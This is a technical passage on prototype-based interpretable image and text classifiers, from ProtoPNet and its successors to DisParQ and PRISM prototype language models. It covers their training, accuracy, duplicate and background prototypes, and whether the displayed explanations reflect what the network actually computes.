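In ProtoPNet's first stage, the final weights stay fixed at 1 and −0.5 while training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The loss is the cross-entropy plus two further terms, each multiplied by a constant that sets its influence:

- The cluster cost is the squared distance between an image's closest patch and the closest prototype of its own class, averaged over the training images.
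- The separation cost is the same average for prototypes of all other classes, with a minus sign, so that a larger distance lowers the loss.

If the two head prototypes were the closest of their kinds, the sparrow would contribute 0.0195 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost. Both terms require only the species name, so nobody has to label heads or wings. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) uses the same score and cluster cost for security data.

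In the second stage, projection, the program replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest patch from all training images of its class. From then on, the patch shown on the screen is the one whose embedding the network uses.

In the third stage, training adjusts only the final weights. The loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of every weight that connects a prototype to a class other than its own. The penalty pushes these weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues added it to reduce reasoning of the form "this bird is of one species because it lacks the features of another".

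A builder can repeat the three stages, but must run projection after the last change to the backbone and then adjust only the final-layer weights. Training the backbone after projection changes the embeddings of the training patches, so the prototypes no longer match the patches on display.

### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves the answer unchanged for an image that the network already classified correctly, provided that four assumptions hold and the right class had a large enough lead:

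- For each prototype, the image's closest patch is the same before and after projection.
- Each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from that patch. For prototypes of the right class, the patch must also be fairly close to begin with.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes.
- The final weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others.

The necessary lead is 2*m* log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where *m* is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the prototypes may move.

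This is a demanding requirement. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must exceed 13.8 whatever δ is, which means odds of more than a million to one in favour of the right class over the runner-up. With δ at 0.5, a prototype of the right class may move at most 22% of its distance from the image's closest patch, so that patch must be at least 4.5 times as far from the old prototype as the training patch that replaces it. Images that match a prototype very closely will often fail this condition.

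The conclusion assumes weights of 0, but training starts with −0.5. The algebra in the sparrow example shows that equal negative weights do not change which class wins, so the conclusion carries over to the first projection, with a correspondingly larger lead. It does not carry over to later rounds, when the weights have become unequal.

Despite the theorem, several successors of ProtoPNet leave projection out, mainly because it reduced accuracy, according to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023). A builder should measure accuracy on held-out images just before and just after projection. If accuracy drops sharply, the learned prototypes were not close to any real patch, and pictures of "the nearest patch" would have misrepresented them.

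### Prototypes that several classes share

Ten prototypes for each of 200 species make a long explanation, and some are redundant when classes share features. ProtoPNet's separation cost penalises prototypes that match images of other classes, so it favours features unique to one class. This suits bird species with distinctive markings, but in medicine the same sign often occurs in several diseases.

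ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes from different classes after training. ProtoPool, from *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), starts with a common pool of prototypes and learns which classes use each one. For 196 car models, *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* lists 1,960 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 480 for ProtoPShare and 195 for ProtoPool. But when classes share prototypes, a match no longer points to a single class, so a viewer has to know the weights to see what the match implies.

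*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduced ProtoTree, which also shares prototypes but arranges them in a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype. An image follows one branch if it contains a good match for the prototype and the other if it does not, until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. In a tree nine levels deep, a decision involves at most nine comparisons. During training, an image follows both branches to varying degrees, but afterwards the builder can convert the model into a tree with yes-or-no steps.

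The ProtoTree paper reports a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and higher accuracy on images of birds and cars. It also calls the model fully simulatable, meaning a person could work out its output from the explanation. That depends on whether the person would match image parts to prototypes the same way the model does, which only a test with people can establish.

A tree has two weaknesses that a weighted sum does not. When the image follows only one branch at each step, a mistake near the top sends it to the wrong part of the tree, and later evidence cannot correct this. Some paths also consist largely of failed matches, so the explanation mostly lists features that the bird does not have.

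### Sparse, positive evidence

*PIP-Net* (2023) changes how prototypes are learned. It argues that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree push images of the same class towards the same prototypes, even when the images look different. In its clip-art example, two children are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog. A person would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog, but ProtoPNet's training allows a single prototype for both, because the backbone can lower the cluster cost just as well by giving suns and dogs the same embedding.

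In PIP-Net, each number in a patch's embedding stands for one prototype, so there is no separate list of stored vectors. The network applies a softmax across these numbers, so a higher score for one prototype lowers the scores for the others. For example, scores of 5, 1 and 0 become about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, and the patch counts almost entirely as a match to the first prototype. As in ProtoPNet, the network then keeps the highest score for each prototype across all positions. The final layer has no negative weights, and training sets most of its weights to zero.

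PIP-Net gives much shorter explanations than ProtoPNet. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) trained both networks to classify mammograms as benign or malignant. ProtoPNet used all 400 of its prototypes. PIP-Net used 90 on average, of which about 27 contributed to a typical image, though these numbers varied widely between the three training runs.

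However, the competition did not give each prototype a clear meaning. For every prototype that responded to any lesions, Pathak and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring training patches and measured the share that showed the prototype's most common type of abnormality, either a mass or a calcification. The average was 31% for PIP-Net and 37% for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net did slightly better with finer categories, such as the shape of a mass, but stayed below 40% on all of them.

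PIP-Net also has no projection step, so no single training patch equals a prototype. The display shows the patches that activate it most instead.

### Showing several patches, or a spread

A single patch doesn't show which of its properties matters. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) addresses this by replacing the stored point with a ball around a centre. All patches inside the ball get the same maximum score. If the ball extends to a squared distance of 0.02, the maximum score is log(1.02/0.02) = 3.93, so the sparrow's head at 0.0195 would score 3.93 instead of 3.954.

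Because the network treats every patch in the ball as equally good, any training patch inside it illustrates the prototype equally well, and the display can show several. If they all have a striped crown but differ in background and lighting, the viewer can reasonably guess that the crown is what counts.

A probabilistic prototype also describes the spread of a class. Le and colleagues include designs that represent each class by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a variance, instead of the single point used in earlier networks. A difference of 0.2 can then count heavily in a number that typically varies by 0.1 within the class and very little in one that varies by 0.4. The variances work like the feature weights in LVQ, except that each prototype can have its own. This approach suits diseases whose appearance varies, and it can represent uncertainty. But a photograph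 can't show a variance, so the picture conveys less of what the model stores.

Designers also have to choose whether to store typical cases, borderline cases or both. ST-ProtoPNet stores both, with typical prototypes far from the boundary between classes and borderline prototypes near it. Typical cases are easier to recognise as members of the class, while borderline cases show where the model separates one class from another.

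### Retrieving individual training cases

Exemplar networks compare a new image with the training images instead of with learned prototypes. Papernot and McDaniel's deep *k*-nearest neighbours (2018) stores the embeddings of the training images at every layer of an ordinary trained network. For a new image, it finds the closest training images at each layer and chooses the class that their labels support best. Disagreement among these labels suggests that the image is unusual.

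ProtoAttend, which Arik and Pfister introduced in 2019, trains the network to retrieve stored cases. It gives each candidate training image a weight, usually zero, and classifies a weighted blend of the few images with nonzero weights. The weights show how much each retrieved case contributed.

Like the nearest-neighbour rule, retrieval keeps rare cases and shows real ones, so it needs no projection step. But the system must store the training cases or their embeddings, which may be a problem with patient data. It also usually compares whole images, so a doctor can see that two scans match but not which parts match.

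The network must also base its decision on the retrieved cases. If a hospital runs an ordinary classifier and displays similar scans next to its answer, the scans are a post-hoc explanation, even if they look relevant. Similarly, Le and colleagues do not count nearest-neighbour search over frozen embeddings as prototype learning, because the stored cases play no part in training.

### Accuracy and the choice of distance

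Chen and colleagues originally reported accuracies between 76.1% and 80.2% on cropped bird photographs, at most 3.5 percentage points below the same backbones without prototypes. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* found that the published code used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, which makes results look better than they would be on new images. Several successors also had no separate validation set. The paper's reruns with the original code and instructions came close to the reported accuracies but did not reproduce them.

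A more recent paper, *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, suggests that the distance measure was part of the difficulty. Moffett, Willard and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart by Euclidean distance but identical by cosine similarity. Accuracy improved in all five architectures they tested.

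The paper's appendix (2026) gives results for ProtoPNet on 200 bird species, with settings chosen using validation images. The right-hand column gives the estimated share of prototypes that are still distinct after projection.

| Backbone | Similarity | Accuracy | Distinct prototypes | Share left after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | Euclidean | 69.2% | 1,983 | 64.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | Cosine | 78.6% | 1,062 | 28.9% |
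| ResNet-50 | Euclidean | 84.5% | 1,682 | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Cosine | 86.5% | 829 | 29.1% |
| VGG-19 | Euclidean | 69.2% | 2,134 | 81.8% |
| VGG-19 | Cosine | 73.4% | 809 | 39.0% |

Every run had a limited computing budget, so the results in the table partly reflect how easy each version is to tune. The choice of backbone made at least as much difference as the similarity measure. The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on wildlife photographs, which probably explains much of its lead.

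### Duplicate prototypes

The shares in the table fall below 100% because several prototypes can have the same nearest training patch, and projection then makes them identical. ProtoPNet's loss does not prevent this, because the cluster cost only requires one prototype of the class to be close to each image, so all ten may represent the head.

Duplicate prototypes count the same evidence more than once. If the clay-coloured sparrow's head were stored twice, with a weight of 1 each time, a single match of 3.954 would add 7.908 to the total, and the display would show it as two separate reasons. Exact duplicates are easy to find, and the builder can merge them without changing any decision by keeping one copy and giving it the sum of the weights. The number of prototypes chosen before training is therefore only an upper limit on the number of distinct patches after projection, which is the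 number to report.

Near-duplicates are harder to remove because they come from different patches. In mammograms, Pathak and colleagues found several ProtoPNet prototypes that all showed the pectoral muscle, a triangular area at the edge of the image. They also tested BRAIxProtoPNet++, which takes every prototype from a different training image but still learned several prototypes for irregular masses with spiky edges. Some other designs add a loss term that pushes the prototypes of a class apart in the embedding, but prototypes that are far apart there can still look alike to a radiologist.

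### Background prototypes

A prototype can also represent background, such as water, a branch or the black border of a scan. Chen and colleagues noticed that when the training patches nearest to a prototype came from many classes, the prototype usually showed background, and they removed such prototypes automatically. This removes backgrounds that carry no information about the class, but misses the dangerous ones that are associated with a single class. If nearly all photographs of one seabird show open sea, for example, the patches nearest to a "sea" prototype will come from that class, and the prototype will be kept.

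ProtoPool reduces the influence of prototypes that match background across the whole image by subtracting each prototype's average score over all positions from its maximum score. If every patch in a picture of open sky scores 5, the difference is zero. If one patch scores 5 and the other 48 score 0.5, the difference is about 4.4. A small piece of background, such as a branch or a text label on an X-ray, would still get a high score.

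Pathak and colleagues measured the problem using radiologists' annotations. They counted a prototype as relevant if even one of its ten best-matching training patches covered the centre of a marked lesion. By this lenient standard, only 36% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were relevant, 30% of BRAIxProtoPNet++'s and 28% of PIP-Net's. Yet ProtoPNet classified the same dataset almost as well as the same type of backbone without prototypes, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.80. A builder who checks only accuracy or a few attractive examples can easily miss that most of the prototypes show something other than disease. Viewing the ten best matches for every prototype is tedious but quickly reveals this.

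### Negative weights

Refitting the final layer is meant to remove negative evidence, but the penalty may leave some. In the mammogram study, all 400 of ProtoPNet's prototypes kept non-zero weights, and an average of 84 per image contributed negatively.

Unequal negative weights can reverse a decision without the usual display showing it. Suppose that species B's prototype has a weight of −0.5 for species A, and A's prototype has no weight for B. An image scores 3.0 on A's prototype and 2.8 on B's. A's total is 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6, so B wins with 2.8. A display of B's best match shows a convincing likeness, but the image resembled A's prototype more. B won because of the subtraction from A's total, which is evidence against A rather than a closer likeness to B.

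A builder can detect this by adding up the positive and negative contributions separately for the winning class and the runner-up, and checking how often the answer changes when the negative ones are set to zero. Some variants prevent the problem. One fixes all weights at 1 for a prototype's own class and −1 for the rest, and another removes the connections to other classes. In both, the ranking of the classes depends only on how well the image matches each class's own prototypes.

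Using only positive evidence also has a limit, because some classes are defined by what is missing. In the clip-art example, the children are sad when there is neither a sun nor a dog, but no single patch can show that both are absent. The class "benign" can pose a similar difficulty. When Pathak and colleagues examined PIP-Net's explanation for one malignant mammogram, the prototypes for "malignant" matched the lesion, while those for "benign" matched other parts of the breast.

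## Using large pretrained models and language models

ProtoPNet and most of its successors adjust the backbone while learning the prototypes. With a large pretrained model, a builder can instead freeze the backbone and add a layer of prototypes. This takes far less training and lets someone with a few hundred medical images use a backbone trained on millions of photographs.

A common choice is DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Its base version has about 86 million parameters. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and turns each patch into an embedding of 768 numbers. It also produces a class token, which summarises the whole image in another 768 numbers. Each patch embedding can contain information from every other patch, so leakage is still possible.

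The standard way to classify with a frozen backbone is to train a linear probe, a single linear layer on the class token. It takes little compute and is accurate, so it is the right baseline for a prototype layer.

### Frozen or tuned features

*Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2023) describes an early framework of this kind, called IDEAL. The frozen backbone turns every training image into an embedding, and a clustering method picks prototypes from these embeddings. A new image gets the class of the nearest prototype, or the majority class among the nearest few. The usual clustering method, *k*-means, returns averages that match no real image. Angelov and colleagues therefore also tried representing each cluster with a real image, and report a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

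In one of their examples, the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a ship are all ships, at distances of 28.1, 28.3 and 28.7. Showing only the nearest one would suggest a more specific match than the model found.

Frozen features have two practical advantages. A builder can add a class by adding its prototypes, without retraining the model and risking that it forgets the old classes. The backbone also can't learn misleading clues from the new dataset. IDEAL did better with frozen features than with fine-tuned ones on bird photographs with such clues, although the gap narrowed for large vision transformers.

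The price can be accuracy, as a design by Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, illustrates. It learns part prototypes in two stages:

1. With the backbone frozen, the program discards background patches and sorts the remaining patches of each class into three or five groups. Each patch belongs to one group, and the groups have roughly equal sizes. The running average of each group becomes a prototype.
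2. With the prototypes fixed, the program inserts one new block into the backbone. At first this block passes its input through unchanged. Training then adjusts only this block and the weight of each prototype.

Classification works much as in ProtoPNet, except that each prototype counts only towards its own class.

The model classified 77.96% of the bird photographs correctly after the first stage and 91.02% after the second. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) measured 90.4% for a linear probe on the same birds and the same type of backbone. Part prototypes on frozen features were thus about 12 percentage points less accurate than the linear probe, and tuning the features closed that gap.

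Without the grouping rules in the first stage, accuracy was 9.25%, because the program no longer sorted similar patches into the same group. But the parts of a bird differ in size, so groups of equal size may split a wing in two or merge a beak with something else.

A stronger backbone does not prevent duplicate prototypes. Zhu and colleagues drew a box around the image region that best matched each of a class's prototypes, then measured how little the boxes overlapped, with 100% meaning no overlap. ProtoPNet on DINOv2, with five prototypes per class, classified 88.16% of the birds correctly but scored only 12% on this measure because most of a class's prototypes matched the same place. Zhu and colleagues' own model scored 94%.

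Because their second stage changes the patch embeddings, the builder should search again for each prototype's nearest training patches before displaying any.

Some methods show prototypes for a frozen model without using them to classify. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) rotates a classifier's features so that each one responds to a single visual concept, and undoes the rotation in the last layer so that the predictions stay the same. An image generator then produces pictures that strongly activate each feature. This requires no access to patient data, which is useful for a hospital, but the pictures are synthetic, and they are post-hoc explanations because the classifier doesn't compare its inputs with them.

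### DisParQ: sixteen prototypes per image

DisParQ, which Pardyl and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps the whole backbone frozen and learns its prototypes without class labels. All classes share 1,024 prototypes, which the paper calls concepts. An image passes through the model as follows:

1. The model combines the patch embeddings from the backbone's last four blocks and enlarges the grid to 32 by 32 positions.
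2. It compares every position with all 1,024 prototypes. A softmax makes the prototypes compete for each position.
3. It keeps the 16 prototypes with the highest average scores across the image and assigns each position to exactly one of them.
4. For each resulting region, it computes how the region's average embedding differs from the prototype, and replaces this difference with the closest combination of entries from a codebook. The result is an attribute, which might record what type of wheel a "wheel" region shows.
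5. A small transformer, the decoder, receives the map of prototypes and attributes and predicts the backbone's class token from it.

The decoder is trained to match the real class token. A linear layer trained on the decoder's output then assigns the class, and this is the only step that uses labels. The decoder receives only the 16 prototypes, their positions and their attributes, so the classifier can't use any other information about the image. That description takes up 5,792 bits, less than a kilobyte.

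The next table compares DisParQ with a linear probe on the same DINOv2 backbone. It also includes ProtoQuant, another design for frozen backbones, which predicts directly from prototype similarity scores.

| Dataset | Linear probe | DisParQ | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 83.4% | 83.2% | – |
| Places365, scenes | 55.4% | 55.3% | – |
| Birds, 200 species | 90.4% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
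| Cars, 196 models | 93.2% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| Dogs, 120 breeds | 88.6% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| Flowers | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

Pardyl and colleagues report 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet for ProtoQuant, compared with 81.1% for a supervised vision transformer of similar size. Prototype models therefore need not lose several points of accuracy on general photographs, as was once assumed. They still lose more on some tasks where the classes differ only in detail, as many medical classes do.

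DisParQ is accurate, but its explanations are less direct than ProtoPNet's. ProtoPNet computes a class score as a weighted sum of similarities, so a reader can see how much each prototype added. DisParQ's decoder mixes the 16 prototypes in ways that obscure their individual contributions. To find out how much a prototype mattered, Pardyl and colleagues remove it, decode the rest and measure how far the class score falls. In their examples, the four largest drops made up between 56% and 100% of the total. This test is sensible, but it infers a prototype's importance from the effect of removing it rather than reading it directly from the model's calculation.

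The attributes are also harder to interpret than the prototypes. Identifying the 16 prototypes takes 160 of the 5,792 bits, while the attributes take 1,536. Without the attributes, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 12.2 points. A display that lists "wheel, door, headlight" therefore leaves out information that the classifier's accuracy depends on, and the codebook entries containing that information have no names.

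### Accuracy, computing cost and reading effort

A claim that prototypes "scale" may be about accuracy, computing requirements or the effort of reading the model. Accuracy on ImageNet is good. Computing requirements are rarely a problem either. For example, in an ImageNet classifier with embeddings of 768 numbers, at four bytes each, an embedding takes up about 3 kilobytes.

| What the model stores | Number of vectors | Memory | Inspection at 30 seconds each |
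|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ's shared prototypes | 1,024 | 3.1 MB | 8.5 hours |
| 10 prototypes for each of 1,000 classes | 10,000 | 31 MB | 83 hours |
| One exemplar per training image | 1.28 million | 3.9 GB | 10,700 hours |

Comparing 10,000 prototypes with the 256 patches of an image takes about 2 billion multiplications, on top of roughly 22 billion for the backbone. If every prototype has a weight for every class, as in ProtoPNet, the final layer holds 10 million weights, more than the 7.7 million numbers in the prototypes. Linking each prototype only to its own class reduces the final layer to 10,000 weights. Memory becomes an obstacle only if the builder wants to retrieve parts of individual training cases, because storing every patch of every ImageNet training image would take about 1 TB.

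Eighty-three hours of inspection is about two working weeks, and it allows only thirty seconds per prototype to look at the ten best matches and decide what they have in common. The inspection also has to be repeated after each retraining. DisParQ's 1,024 prototypes would take about a day, but its codebooks hold more than a million entries, too many for anyone to inspect. With exemplars, a user looks only at the few cases that the model retrieves. That is manageable for each decision, but mislabelled cases can stay in memory until they appear in an explanation.

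Medical classifiers often have few classes, which makes it much easier to inspect every prototype. A classifier with ten prototypes for each of five diagnoses has 50 prototypes, which take 25 minutes to inspect at 30 seconds each. Its builder should inspect them all, and has little reason to accept a design with thousands of prototypes.

### What the backbone still decides

In a classifier that uses 10,000 prototypes with the base version of DINOv2, the prototypes make up about 8% of the parameters. DisParQ's 1,024 prototypes are less than 1% of the size of the backbone. The backbone turns pixels into embeddings, and so determines which images count as similar.

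In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, for example, tuning raised accuracy from 77.96% to 91.02% without changing the prototypes. It changed only the prototypes' weights and the embeddings, and therefore the distances between embeddings. Someone who had inspected every prototype before the tuning would have seen nothing to explain why the tuned model classified hundreds of test photographs differently.

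Accuracy depends on the backbone in the same way. Pardyl and colleagues tested DisParQ with seven configurations of six backbones, and in six of the seven its accuracy was within 2 points of a linear probe on the same backbone. They warn that the method inherits the backbone's biases, and that even visually coherent prototypes may encode spurious correlations. For example, if a backbone places chest X-rays from the same machine close together, a prototype can represent the machine even though the lungs in its images look alike.

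Angelov and colleagues concede that prototype methods often rely on a similarity measure that nobody can interpret, and they treat this as a separate open problem. It is hard to keep separate in a safety case, because the statement "this scan is closest to these three malignant cases" can describe the computation accurately without explaining why the scan is closest to them.

### Classifying text by its nearest sentences

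A prototype classifier for text uses a pretrained language model to turn a sentence into an embedding, then compares the embedding with prototypes. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced Proto-Trex, in which the prototypes correspond to whole training sentences or to short sequences of words.

A sentence embedding contains much that is irrelevant to a given task. A film review's embedding may reflect its topic, length and style as well as whether the critic liked the film. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, therefore learn a weight *w*ᵢ for each number in the embedding, much as LVQ learns feature weights. The weighted cosine similarity between embeddings **u** and **v** is

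Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ²) √(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ²))

With embeddings from the language model BERT, the weights raised accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1% at sorting news articles by topic, and from 80.5% to 82.1% at separating positive from negative film reviews. A different language model gave the best result on news, 88.1%. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that these accuracies are not competitive with ordinary classifiers and that the encoder remains a black box.

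Their examples also raise doubt about how much a matching sentence explains. One review complains about a clumsy last scene, and its closest prototype is a review that calls a different film plodding, poorly written and weakly acted. The two share little except that both are negative, so the match adds little to the prediction "negative". The same prototype is also the best match for another negative review in their short list of examples.

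To make matches more specific, Fanconi and colleagues highlight the words that matter most for the similarity, which they find by deleting words one at a time. Removing the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points, while keeping only those words lowered it by 2.6. The highlighting thus identifies words the model depends on, but it is post hoc and requires many extra runs of the language model.

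A builder may also want to explain a large language model that already does the classifying. *Learning to Explain* (2025) proposes a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the large one. The surrogate clusters the sentences of the training texts, shows each cluster centre as the nearest real sentence, and classifies a new text by adding up the predictions for its sentences. The explanation is part of the surrogate's computation, but it is only indirect evidence about the large model, because the two models can reach the same answer for different reasons.

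### Exemplars for the next word

Generating text is also classification, repeated many times: at each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, applied the nearest-neighbour rule to this task. They ran a trained language model over a text collection and stored an entry for every token, consisting of the embedding of the preceding text and the token that followed. To predict the next token in a new text, their system finds the stored embeddings closest to the current one and lets the tokens that followed them vote. A neighbour at squared distance *d* gets a vote proportional to *e*⁻ᵈ. The final probability is a mixture:

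*p* = λ *p*(memory) + (1 − λ) *p*(network)

Suppose a text reads "the adrenal glands sit on top of the", and the three nearest stored passages continue with "kidneys" at distance 1, "kidneys" at distance 2 and "liver" at distance 3. The votes are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so the memory gives "kidneys" a probability of 0.91. If the network alone gives it 0.40 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.53.

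In this example, the passages explain only part of the prediction. The three passages account exactly for the 0.23, but the other 0.30 comes from the ordinary network, which provides no examples. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best value of λ was 0.25 when the memory held the network's own training text, so the network kept three quarters of the weight.

The usual measure of quality for language models is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. Adding a memory of 103 million entries from Wikipedia to a network of 247 million parameters lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. A network trained on 100 million tokens, with a memory of about 3 billion, reached 13.73, better than the 15.17 of the same kind of network trained on all 3 billion. Memory was particularly useful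 for names, facts and other rare patterns. The default setting retrieved 1,024 neighbours per word, too many for anyone to read, but eight were enough to beat the previous record.

The memory holds 103 million embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, which would fill 422 GB at four bytes per number. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each embedding to 64 bytes for the search, which reduces the total to 6.6 GB.

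Adding a memory to a language model can lower its perplexity but make it worse at reasoning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added memories to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A memory of 610 million tokens (44 GB) reduced Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74. It also tended to help with simple tasks such as recognising whether a review was positive. But Llama 2's accuracy fell from 14.8% to 12.1% on school mathematics problems, and there were smaller losses on most other reasoning tests.

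Poor retrieval is only part of the cause. Geng and colleagues also ran tests in which the correct answer was always among the neighbours, and Llama 3 still scored only 46% and 50% on two sets of factual questions. One question was which actor had appeared in two particular television series. The memory supplied actors from one of them, because each stored entry matched part of the question and nothing combined the two facts. Classification by similarity has no step for combining cases, which matters for any diagnosis that depends on a combination of findings.

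*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that these memories reduce perplexity but can make generated text worse. Geng and colleagues describe earlier evidence that the memories help with only a narrow set of words and become less reliable as the text gets longer.

### Language models with built-in prototypes

Two designs from 2026 train prototypes as part of the language model. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces self-attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pass information between words, with channels controlled by prototypes. Each layer has 32 prototypes, one per channel. A word adds information to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later words receive information from the channels whose prototypes they resemble. Some prototypes come to respond to recognisable concepts, such as "woman".

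These prototypes are trained parameters that are not tied to particular training cases, so they cannot explain an output by pointing to a similar case. The largest version has 12 layers and, judging by its dimensions, roughly 40 million parameters. Its perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an otherwise identical model with self-attention, but a language model judge preferred its texts. In a smaller version, perplexity got slightly worse when the context grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, while the model with self-attention improved. Yordanov and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the channels.

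Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, went much further in size with PRISM, which has up to 1.6 billion parameters. PRISM keeps the standard transformer and adds prototypes only at the output. A direct copy of ProtoPNet would need a weight from every prototype to every token. With 16,384 prototypes and the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that PRISM uses, that would be more than 820 million weights. PRISM instead places the prototypes in the same space as the transformer's final embedding **z**. It computes the cosine similarity between **z** and each prototype **p**ᵢ, sets negative values to zero and keeps the highest ones, 32 in the largest model. With *a*ᵢ for these similarities and **r** for whatever the prototypes fail to reproduce, the embedding is

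**z** = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ**p**ᵢ + **r**

The usual output layer, a matrix *W*, turns this into a score for every token:

*W***z** = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*W***p**ᵢ) + *W***r**

Each prototype therefore makes an exact, separate contribution to every score. One prototype in the largest model raises the scores of "imaging", "scanning" and "scans". One of the training passages that activate it is about patients who had CT or MRI scans.

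The equation holds for any vectors **p**ᵢ, even random ones, because **r** is by definition the remainder, so its exactness does not show that the prototypes are meaningful. The scores are always *W***z**, as in an ordinary language model. The prototypes get their meaning from training, which penalises a large remainder and pulls prototypes and embeddings towards each other. An evaluation should therefore measure how much the model depends on **r**. In a model with 124 million parameters that Ley and colleagues trained on simple children's stories, removing the remainder raised perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6, while removing the prototypes raised it to more than 11,000. That model relies much more on the prototypes than on the remainder, but an explanation that leaves out the remainder is incomplete.

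The next table compares PRISM with ordinary models of the same size. The benchmark score is the average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, where random guessing would get about 36%.

| Training text | Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Benchmarks, ordinary | Benchmarks, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
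| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, 10 billion tokens | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The fourth row shows a clear loss at the same size as the third, so the third row is not good evidence that the loss disappears with size. The model in the third row came from a later run with better settings. On the Nemotron-CC text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the level that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. By comparison, the prototypes add only 1.7% to the parameters of the largest model, and training still runs at 97% of the usual speed.

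Adding such prototypes to an already trained language model worked less well than adding them to a vision model. Ley and colleagues tried it on the children's stories and lost no predictive quality, but the average similarity between a prototype and its closest training token was at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained the whole model with prototypes from the start. Prototypes that far from any real text are hard to present as examples. For now, a builder who wants prototypes that closely match real text has to train the language model from scratch.

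For classification, prototype layers work on backbones of about 86 million parameters and on 1,000 classes, with almost no loss of accuracy. For open-ended generation, the largest model trained with prototypes in these experiments has 1.6 billion parameters, and the largest with an added memory of exemplars has 7 to 8 billion. The leading language models of 2026 are almost certainly much larger.

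Even in a model with 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM's prototypes explain only one token at a time. They can explain why the model predicts "imaging" after "magnetic resonance", but a recommendation to operate spans many tokens, and most of the computation behind it happens in the layers before the prototypes. Ley and colleagues propose extending the method to whole documents and to the transformer's inner layers, but have not yet done either.

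## Checking that the explanation describes the computation

Anyone can check that ProtoPNet's scores add up to its class totals. The pictures that mark where each score came from need separate tests, because the program draws them by a rule that it does not use to classify the image.

### How an exact sum can carry a wrong picture

Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions of the layer before, so the area of the photograph that can influence one position, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the backbones commonly used with ProtoPNet, the receptive field eventually covers the whole image. Any pixel can then affect any of the 49 positions in the 7 by 7 grid.

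ProtoPNet's display stretches the 49 scores to the size of the photograph, as if each score depended only on the square beneath it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) report in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that the published code calculates the receptive field but never uses the result.

Wolf and colleagues constructed a tiny network that shows how wrong the stretched map can be. Its input is a 3 by 3 image with a 1 in the top-left corner and 0 everywhere else. The first layer gives each position the value of its upper-left neighbour, which moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer does the same but keeps only every second position, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid with the 1 at the bottom right. Stretching this grid back to 3 by 3 highlights the bottom-right corner, although the only pixel that mattered is at the top left.

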